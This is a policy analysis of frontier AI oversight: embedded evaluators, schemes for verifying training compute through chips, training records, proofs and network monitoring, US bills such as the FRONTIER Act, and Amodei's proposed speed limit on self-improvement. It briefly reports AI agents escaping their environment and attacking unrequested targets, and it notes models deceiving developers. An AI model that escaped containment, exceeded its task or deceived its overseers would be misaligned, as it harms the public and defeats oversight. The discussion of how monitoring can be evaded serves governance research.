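Companies now assign their own models to capability tiers, and an independent review could make that decision depend less on their judgement. The review should begin as soon as a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached the next tier. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule this out for Astra. The reviewer should also be able to start a review, because Anthropic and METR could look at the same models and disagree about whether they had crossed a warning threshold.

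The developer would then hand over a file of evidence organised around specific claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes this approach, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's claims about safety. Apollo's pilot covers four such claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. For a cyber tier, the file would need results from tests run with safeguards switched off, the amount of effort and computation used for elicitation, records of internal incidents and the private version of any public risk report. The reviewer should sample the original logs, and a second team should be able to repeat the main tests.

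Speed is a serious difficulty. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date the review covered. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after its first public warning about the model. A limit of about 30 days, starting when the file is complete, would be demanding but not absurd for a team that already works inside the company and knows its systems. If the reviewer needed longer, the stricter safeguards could apply in the meantime, so a company would gain nothing by supplying evidence slowly.

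Evaluators should conclude in writing that the model has reached the tier, that it has not, or that the evidence can't settle the question. They should also list any access the company refused, explain how redactions affect the published version and state what changes would make the finding outdated. An authority outside the company should receive the full text. At OpenAI, Transluce's complete findings go only to the company and its foundation's board committee, whose members may be reluctant to act against the company they oversee.

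An unsettled finding should have the same effect as a positive one. Anthropic treated its own doubts about Claude Opus 4 this way. If suitable safeguards don't exist, a public authority should order the work to stop, subject to appeal. The evaluator shouldn't have that power, because an evaluator who could halt a billion-dollar project would face enormous pressure over every sentence, and companies would fight even harder over who got the job. Some proposals in Congress would have the government, rather than the companies, choose the evaluator.

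## Checking compute reports with training records and chips

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can read company records, but they have no independent account of everything the companies' chips have done. Regulators usually have only a compute figure that the developer calculated itself. To check that figure, an outsider has to confirm that the run happened as the developer describes and that no other run was left out. The outsider should be able to do this without receiving the model or its training data, because either could leak.

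### Shavit's scheme

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check compute reports that most later work builds on. It relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Any change to a file gives a different hash, and nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash. A developer can therefore hand over a hash to commit to a file's contents without revealing them.

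The scheme has six steps:

1. Governments keep a register of who owns each AI chip, starting at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training.
2. At random moments, built-in software on each chip briefly pauses it and copies the model parameters in its memory. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy is only a fragment. The developer stores the copy, and the chip stores its hash or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
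3. The developer keeps a training record. It contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved at intervals. The verifier gets only hashes of the record.
4. The verifier picks chips at random from the register and inspects them, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. Inspectors check the serial number, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
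5. For each hash, the developer must produce the training record that explains it. The developer loads the record into a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.
6. The cluster checks the record against the hashes from step 3 and re-runs a few stretches of training, each from one checkpoint to the next. If the results match, it calculates the run's compute from the record and tells the verifier the total.

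The match in step 6 can only be approximate, because the same training steps give slightly different results each time on ordinary hardware.

Re-running everything would take as much compute as the original training, so the verifier has to choose how much to check. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model just above the EU's threshold, saves a checkpoint after every 100 billion of its 20 trillion tokens. The record then has 200 stretches, and re-running two of them takes 1% of the pre-training compute. If a tenth of the stretches were false, re-running 20 chosen at random would take 10% of the compute and have about an 89% chance of catching at least one. If only one stretch were false, the same check would probably miss it.

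### How many chips to inspect

If a share *q* of the chips took part in an undeclared run, and inspectors can always recognise a chip that did, then *n* random inspections find at least one such chip with this probability:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q)^n

A run of Heron's size would take about 3,400 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days at 40% utilization. That is 1% of a fleet of 340,000 chips. If inspectors checked 300 chips chosen at random from that fleet, the chance of finding at least one used in the run would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

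| Share of chips in the undeclared run | Inspections for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |

Fleet size matters only because a run of a given size occupies a smaller share of a larger fleet. In a fleet of 3.4 million chips, the verifier would need about 3,000 inspections to find the same run.

The calculation assumes that the register lists every chip, including those in any undeclared data centre. The verifier must choose the chips at random, and the developer must not be able to predict the choice or replace a chip before the inspection. Monitoring what enters and leaves a data centre would help prevent replacement, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that two parties could do this jointly within two years, mostly with existing fences and cameras.

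Every chip that took part must also carry a readable trace. In Shavit's example, each chip saves a fragment once every ten days on average, so about 5% of chips would save nothing in a month. With 300 inspections, that lowers the chance of detection only slightly, to 94%. If inspectors could recognise only half of the chips involved, the chance would fall to 78%.

The inspected chips must also be chosen independently of one another. Inspecting whole servers, which often hold eight AI chips each, would be more convenient but less informative. If the undeclared run also used whole servers, inspecting 38 of them (304 chips) would find it only about 32% of the time, because after the first chip in a server, the other seven add almost no information.

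False alarms are another difficulty. If one honest chip in 1,000 shows a mismatch because of a fault, inspecting 300 honest chips has a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, therefore proposes that both sides agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch. Otherwise a cheat could blame every mismatch on a fault, or a verifier could treat every fault as cheating.

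Shavit calculates how many chips a verifier would need to inspect each year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run within a month of its end. In a fleet of 100,000 H100s, the verifier would need to inspect 771 chips a year to catch a run of about 10^25 FLOP, and 60 to catch one of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. For a worldwide fleet of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching runs of 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

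These figures apply to runs at least twice as large as the limit. A fragment saved before a run reaches the limit doesn't prove that the run exceeded it, since the developer might have stopped there. To catch runs of 10^26 FLOP, a verifier would have to plan inspections around a limit of 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Shavit presented the scheme as a set of problems to solve, and several remain. Many older chips lack the security features it needs. Chips used for AI training also run weather models and other scientific work, so some would have to be exempt until a verifier can distinguish that work from training. Most importantly, nobody has proved that a developer cannot construct a false training record that passes the tests. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed proof of training as needing research and development.

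### Cheaper tests of a training record

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe a test that takes little enough compute to apply to every segment of a training record. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. For each checkpoint, the verifier measures how well the model predicts a sample of the text it was reportedly trained on just before that checkpoint. If the developer invented the checkpoint or skipped much of the text, the effect is weak or missing.

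The method also uses a hash of the data set to determine the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one item would change the whole order, which makes it much harder to fit a false record to an existing model.

The researchers tested this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and on published models with up to a billion parameters. Sampling 1% of the text took 1.3% as much compute as the original training, before any re-runs, and the full set of checks caught every attack then known from earlier work. But the tests can miss small amounts of undeclared data, and the verifier sees the model and the data unless both sides use something like Shavit's trusted cluster. The GPT-2 run took roughly 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, about 1.5 million times less than the EU's threshold.

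A newer system, described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), has the developer produce the evidence during training. It computes a compact fingerprint of the parameters at every update and adds it to a signed chain of records, in which each entry depends on the one before. It then re-runs a random 1% of the updates. The sampling formula applies here too. If a developer falsified 300 updates, the re-runs would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

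Liu and Sharma tested their system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At 2 billion parameters, it made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. It almost always detected changes to the data that were large enough to corrupt a model, including added data, which Choi and colleagues' test cannot reliably find. If the overhead stayed the same at the frontier, a run of 10^26 FLOP that cost $70 million in chip rental would cost up to $13 million more. That is a lot for a check, but the developer would pay it, and the verifier's own costs are small.

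The practical version assumes that developers cannot forge the output of a protected program running on their own machines. That may be good enough for the system's immediate purpose, a public leaderboard where researchers certify their results, but it is a weak assumption for a company with a large budget and much to hide.

Other prototypes serve commercial customers. *OVIG* (2026) is designed for people who pay someone else to train a model. The provider commits to a record, a committee re-runs randomly chosen parts of it, and the provider gets paid only if every part passes. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a proof-of-concept platform that signs and hashes a job's data and results but handles only small models for tables and images.

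Reinforcement learning is the largest gap in this work. Its training data are the model's own attempts, which do not exist when the run begins, so a developer cannot commit to them in advance. Choi and colleagues exclude it for this reason. Liu and Sharma's system could in principle record the parameter updates, but they tested it on pre-training. A verifier using these tools today would therefore learn mainly about pre-training, which has become the least informative stage for judging what a model can do.

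None of these methods can show that a developer has disclosed every training run. A developer could supply an accurate record of one run and omit another, so Shavit's scheme starts with the chips.

### Proofs that need no trusted cluster

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a computer carried out a calculation correctly. Anyone can check it within seconds without seeing the private data. For a training run, such a proof could replace the trusted cluster, which both sides may find hard to agree on.

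Producing the proof still takes a lot of computing time. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews systems that prove single steps of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each proof takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving every step of a 90-day run on the same hardware would take almost 250 years.

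In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang think random sampling can solve this. The developer would commit to hashes throughout the run and prove only the steps an auditor selects. They estimate the extra cost during training at 2% to 10%, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of that comes from making the chips give exactly the same result each time.

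These are estimates for a system that nobody has built, and its designers expect a working proof of concept to take about three years. The first version would cover only pre-training of dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token. It could not cover Heron, which uses a mixture of experts and reinforcement learning.

### Signed measurements from chips

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is part of a chip that runs a program in isolation, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change it. The chip then signs a statement of which program ran, using a key the manufacturer built into it. Nvidia's H100 already has this feature, which cloud companies sell to customers with sensitive data.

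The signature proves that a genuine chip ran a particular program. It does not cover the owner's other chips, and the verifier has to trust the manufacturer. Researchers have also repeatedly found security flaws in enclaves on ordinary processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April that enclaves on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips. Frontier runs use thousands of chips, so this limit rules out certifying one from start to finish.

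*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) avoids part of this problem for fine-tuning. The model is trained on ordinary hardware, which leaves a hashed record, and an enclave later recalculates selected blocks of layers and steps. The enclave therefore does only a small share of the work, much like the trusted cluster in Shavit's scheme.

A chip could also count its own operations. The H100 has counters that do this, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and their readings are not protected against tampering by the chip's owner. One proposal would add 10,000 small security circuits to each chip, using less than 1% of its area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If work started in January 2027, these chips would become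 widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Even then, a count of operations would not distinguish training from answering users, so the verifier would still need a training record.

### Monitoring the network

Devices outside the chip could be ready sooner, because they can monitor hardware that companies already own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that monitoring the cables between servers is much easier than monitoring the links between a chip and its memory, but that it reveals less about what each chip is doing.

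Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that hashes all data passing in either direction through the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The device sends only the hashes to the verifier, who later picks some at random. The developer must then supply the original data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the output matches. With 3,200 such checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching a developer who misreported 0.1% of the records.

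In this design, passive splitters in the optical cables give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends. Each side can check its copy, so they don't need a chip that both trust.

This would show that declared work accounts for the data that left the building. It would not directly reveal a secret training run inside, but it would make the resulting model harder to get out. In the designers' worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could still leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They regard this leakage as the main unsolved problem.

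They have not built a demonstration device, but they expect one to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, which is about 2,500 times too slow for a typical 100-gigabit link, though commercial equipment already does similar work at much higher speeds.

Cankaya's working paper proposes combining such devices with guards, cameras and sealed rooms for checking the evidence. He wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. He also wants it to identify every individual computation, because a total in FLOP cannot show whether a company runs only approved models. That makes sense for a treaty between rivals, but a regulator needs far less to check a compute threshold.

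*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* has the narrower aim of letting a data centre show that it is not training a frontier model, without revealing what else it is doing. It proposes testing the data centre for compartmentalization, a property that answering users' requests naturally has and frontier training lacks.

### Power and billing records

Existing power meters and cloud bills can each be used to set an upper limit on compute. Based on the figures in *How to Catch a GPU*, a data centre needs about one kilowatt per H100. Heron's 3,400 chips would draw about 3.4 megawatts, or 7.3 million kilowatt-hours over 90 days. At peak speed, they could perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. The meter readings would be consistent with the reported 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and would rule out a run of 10^26.

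Power readings alone would not show what the chips were doing, since scientific simulations also use a lot of power for long periods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often such readings would wrongly suggest AI training.

Classifiers that combine power use with network traffic and chip activity do better. In one set of tests they recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against users who try to disguise their work. Even without disguise, most flags will be false alarms when training is rare. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are AI training and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time for both training and other jobs, it will flag 9 or 10 of the training jobs and about 50 others. A flag can therefore help an inspector decide where to look, but it isn't strong enough evidence to justify a fine.

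Cloud companies know more, because they bill for chip time. Their records show the number and type of chips, how long a customer used them and how the network connected them. Heron's run would appear as about 7.4 million chip-hours. If the records showed 20 million, the reported compute would imply an unusually low utilization of 15%, and the regulator could ask what the other hours were for.

Cloud companies' records are available now and cost little to use. They are independent evidence as long as the cloud company and the developer are separate businesses. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so its records would not be independent. When a developer rents from several providers, each holds only part of the evidence, and a regulator would need the power to collect and combine all the records.

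### Capability tests in secure enclaves

The same hardware could let an outsider test a model without seeing its parameters or showing the developer the questions. The developer would load the encrypted parameters into an enclave, and the tester would load the encrypted questions. The enclave would run the test and release only the score, a signature and a hash of the model. Anyone with a signed hash of the model on sale could compare the two hashes to check that it was the model tested.

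A large model doesn't fit on one chip. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter it would need at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Until enclaves can reliably cover many chips at once, this approach suits only small models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts enclaves for AI oversight in the same category as proof of training, as methods that still need research and development.

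Zero-knowledge proofs are another option. Xia and colleagues cite a system that uses them to prove how well a hidden model performs on inputs an auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations on one 512-token passage took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the UK institute's Zero Energy test used 73.1 million tokens. At 131 seconds per passage, proving a run that long would take about seven months, even for the much smaller 13-billion-parameter model. But proving speeds may be rising quickly. A vendor reports proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, which would reduce the time to 16 days.

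Both methods would certify that a test gave a particular score, but not that the test was any good. Testers who see only a score would also find it hard to elicit a model's full capabilities. Sealed tests would work best for fixed question sets and for confirming that a released model is the one that evaluators examined.

### Signed statements

For now, regulators rely mostly on the weakest form of attestation, a statement an officer signs for the company, with a penalty if it is false. It costs almost nothing and works for any kind of training, but it provides no evidence that the reported compute figure is correct.

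US financial law holds executives personally responsible for such statements. Since 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a company listed in the United States have had to certify its financial reports, and either can face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. The penalties for AI developers fall mainly on the company. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of turnover for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not require them to publish their training compute.

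A penalty deters cheating only if discovery is likely enough. Under Cankaya's rule, cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million. Better checks that raised the chance of discovery from 5% to 95% would raise the expected fine from $15 million to $285 million. In California the same improvement would raise it only from $50,000 to $950,000.

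## US legislative proposals of 2026

No federal statute yet requires an AI developer to test a frontier model, admit an outside evaluator or stop a training run. Several proposals of 2026 would change that, but none had become law by early December. Two House members introduced a bill in July, three senators were negotiating another in September, and Anthropic circulated its own draft in the autumn. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

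### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. The acronym covers risk oversight, transparency, outside evaluation and reporting. The bill grew out of a broader June draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

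The bill uses the same threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Each tier adds duties to those of the previous one.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
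|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year; report on risks from internal use every three months |
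| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Retain a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

The spending test resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal and removes part of the delay in California's law. A company's tier depends on its figures at the start of each month, so a fast-growing developer could count as large before the next calendar year. But a developer must meet both tests to count as large, so a start-up that spends $3 billion of investors' money on training and sells nothing stays in the lowest tier.

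The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in charge of the system. The Under Secretary could raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them. Yet the bill requires the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold. As algorithms improve, models as capable as those covered today would fall below 10^26 operations, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

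Large developers choose their own auditors, under conflict-of-interest rules much like those in Illinois, to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Very large developers must also retain an independent verification organisation, or IVO, which judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The developer chooses the IVO from those the Under Secretary has licensed. An IVO can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it reported the fault and the developer ignored its advice. The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before the government sees it.

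The standard that IVOs apply could allow a good deal of risk. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If a company credibly expects its model to bring $100 billion in benefits, then on a literal reading the model would pass even with a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected cost of that disaster is $50 billion.

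Incident reporting rules would be stricter than those in state laws. A developer would have 72 hours to report unauthorised access to a model's parameters, a loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that developers would have to report these incidents even if no harm occurred, and interprets "loss of control" to include any model that breaks out of its test environment. Under that interpretation, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the Hugging Face attack once it had good reason to believe that its agents had escaped.

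### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that finds such a risk must refer the case within 72 hours. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million per violation per day.

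The required showing may be easier to make than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, so the risk only has to be foreseeable and material. Read literally, the bill requires the risk to exist now but does not require the disaster to be near, though a court might well demand more.

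The bill would bar federal officials from restricting a frontier model on these grounds in any other way. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos without publishing its evidence. Under the bill, the department would have had to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order. Officials could still try to use export controls on other grounds, such as the transfer of technology to foreigners.

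Except in an emergency, the IVO recommends corrections, and under the bill, regulations would determine when a developer must make them. The Attorney General can seek an injunction and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of the ordinary duties.

### State law and the bill's progress

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that deploy or use AI, and their protections for minors. Their attorneys general could sign up to receive federal reports and enforce the federal duties. This preemption of state law covers fewer subjects than the June draft's did, but the summary mentions no expiry date.

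The narrower preemption won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, had objected to the June draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation likes that it licenses verifiers instead of setting technical standards in law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had campaigned against preemption, was less satisfied and published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

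Another worry is whether the government could run the system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the Under Secretary's duties, which would include reviewing every developer's incident reports, licensing the IVOs, collecting fees and advising on emergency orders. The main regulations would be due within 180 days. The largest developers would have to retain an IVO within a year of the office first licensing one with room for a client, so if the office never licenses such an IVO, that duty never begins.

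LegiScan's *US HB9925* records that the House referred the bill to its energy and science committees. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face attack, new language on containing models. On 19 November, about six weeks before the bill would lapse, Trahan published a summary of an updated version in a news release carried by Targeted News Service, with the full text still to come.

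### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports its terms, citing Reuters. They differ from the House bill's in two main ways. The Senate bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, which at the time meant those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and it would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.

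A duty of care covers dangers that legislators did not think to list, but a company may not learn exactly what the duty requires until a court or regulator judges its conduct. The draft would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. The draft would override state AI laws, but nobody outside the talks could tell how many because the text had not been published.

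On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. As described in The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not require evaluators to hold a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It would also override some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

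The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary block a model first and keeps it off the market while the company appeals, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government must go to court first and the model stays available while it prepares its case. Going to court first protects a company from a careless or political order like those that critics feared in June. But if the government has a frightening test result that it can't yet fully explain, it might lose valuable days or lose the case. A temporary order followed by a hearing seems the better compromise.

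### Amodei's plan to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on slowing development, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for doing so. The first is that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI). The second is that the Hugging Face attack had shown that a swarm of agents could attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

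He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that anyone complies.

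Companies would keep training models, but would take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm that they are. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

On 30 November, Amodei turned an earlier plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes the testing and auditing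 principle as compulsory testing by the government or licensed third parties, with power to block both releases and internal training.

This is considerably stricter than the draft bill that leaked six weeks earlier. Amodei also disagrees with the draft on state law. He wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance with it to shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause.

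| Proposal | Who tests or checks | Who can block a model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Auditors and licensed IVOs that the developer hires | The Commerce Secretary, subject to a hearing and court review | Overrides rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Senate draft, September | Disputed | The government, subject to challenge in court | Overrides state AI laws |
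| Anthropic's draft, October | Evaluators without a licence | A court, at the government's request | Overrides some state laws |
| Amodei's principles, November | The government or licensed third parties, plus embedded evaluators | The testers | States can go further in most areas |

The newest idea is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI), which Amodei treats as a range of activities. At one end, a model writes code for filtering data, which companies have relied on for years. At the other, which he calls full RSI, each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. To draw a line between them, he proposes that a company wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). A qualified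 agency could lengthen the period substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During the wait, its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. The company has also postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January and paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the short wait as a sign of commercial pressure on a company that had gone public that month.

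### How a speed limit differs from a threshold

Once a model exceeds a threshold, the developer has to test, report or stop. This applies equally to two developers with equally capable models, even if one took a year to improve on its last model and the other took a month. A speed limit instead restricts how quickly a developer's models can improve. The developer can eventually reach any level of ability, but can't pass through several levels before anyone has studied the first.

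The simplest way to measure the rate of progress would be to compare successive models on a fixed set of tests. This has all the problems of capability testing, and the errors in the two scores also combine. Suppose one model scores 60 and the next 66, each with an independent margin of error of 3 points. The margin on the difference is the square root of 3² + 3², or about 4.2, so the true gain could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 10 points. A regulator could therefore measure each model's capability fairly well without knowing how fast the company was progressing.

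Another option is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. According to Parekh, Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure of capability based on perplexity. Perplexity changes smoothly and takes little compute to measure, but it is poorly suited to measuring gains from reasoning training, which can greatly improve a model's mathematics without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

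A regulator could also measure how much AI speeds up a company's research. But Anthropic described its own speed-up as less than twofold, while METR preferred "roughly two". If the legal limit had been two, that difference in wording would have led to a court case over whether Anthropic had exceeded it.

A waiting period avoids much of this difficulty because anyone can count days. Its effect also depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose the next model requires *W* days of research at the present speed, and the newest model would make that research *s* times as fast. Without a wait, the work takes *W/s* days. With a wait of *w* days, it takes *w* + (*W* − *w*)/*s*, provided it isn't finished before the wait ends. The difference is:

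delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

| Speed-up from the newest model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait adds little delay when models help only modestly in building their successors. When they help enormously, which is when Amodei most wants the wait to work, it delays development by nearly its full length. Even if each model built its successor almost instantly, a 14-day wait would limit this runaway process to about 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four.

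For the rule to work, someone has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable. Otherwise, a company could release many small improvements without ever triggering the wait. Anthropic's wait starts after training, so a developer following the same rule could use a nearly finished version of the model in its research before training ends. Safety and capability research also overlap, since a better way to find a model's mistakes can help train a stronger one. Checking compliance would require records of what staff asked the model to do, which evaluators inside the company could see much more easily than a regulator with a compute report.

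### Objections to the plan

Olle Häggström, a critic who wants the companies to stop, calculated that 14-day waits for six model generations would add a total of 84 days before AI escaped human control. He acknowledges that this overstates the delay because it assumes research makes no progress during the waits. At a twofold speed-up, the total is 42 days. Amodei's aim of an extra year would require at least 26 generations with 14-day waits, or about four with 90-day waits. Amodei replies that the short wait is only a first step and may become longer. He regards a complete halt as impractical and undesirable because it would give up AI's benefits and could let authoritarian states develop the technology first.

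In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that Amodei should be setting the terms at all. He argues that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. He notes that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it, and predicts that evaluators without such backing will fail. He expects evaluators who earn far less than the company's engineers to eventually apply for jobs there, and says that any pay high enough to match the engineers' will come from people invested in the company.

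Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The September essay called for governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and the November essay calls for binding tests. But the leaked draft of Anthropic's legal text for Congress supports Karpf's suspicion. Under that draft, the government would have to persuade a court before blocking a model, and evaluators would not need a licence. Legislators have good reason to use the company's technical knowledge but write the enforcement powers themselves.

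Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the safety standard the plan assumes. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's version of the top "woefully inadequate" and argues that the company also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence. If he is right, a law requiring every developer to adopt Anthropic's practices would make the industry more uniform but not safe. He still agrees with Amodei about state law and liability.

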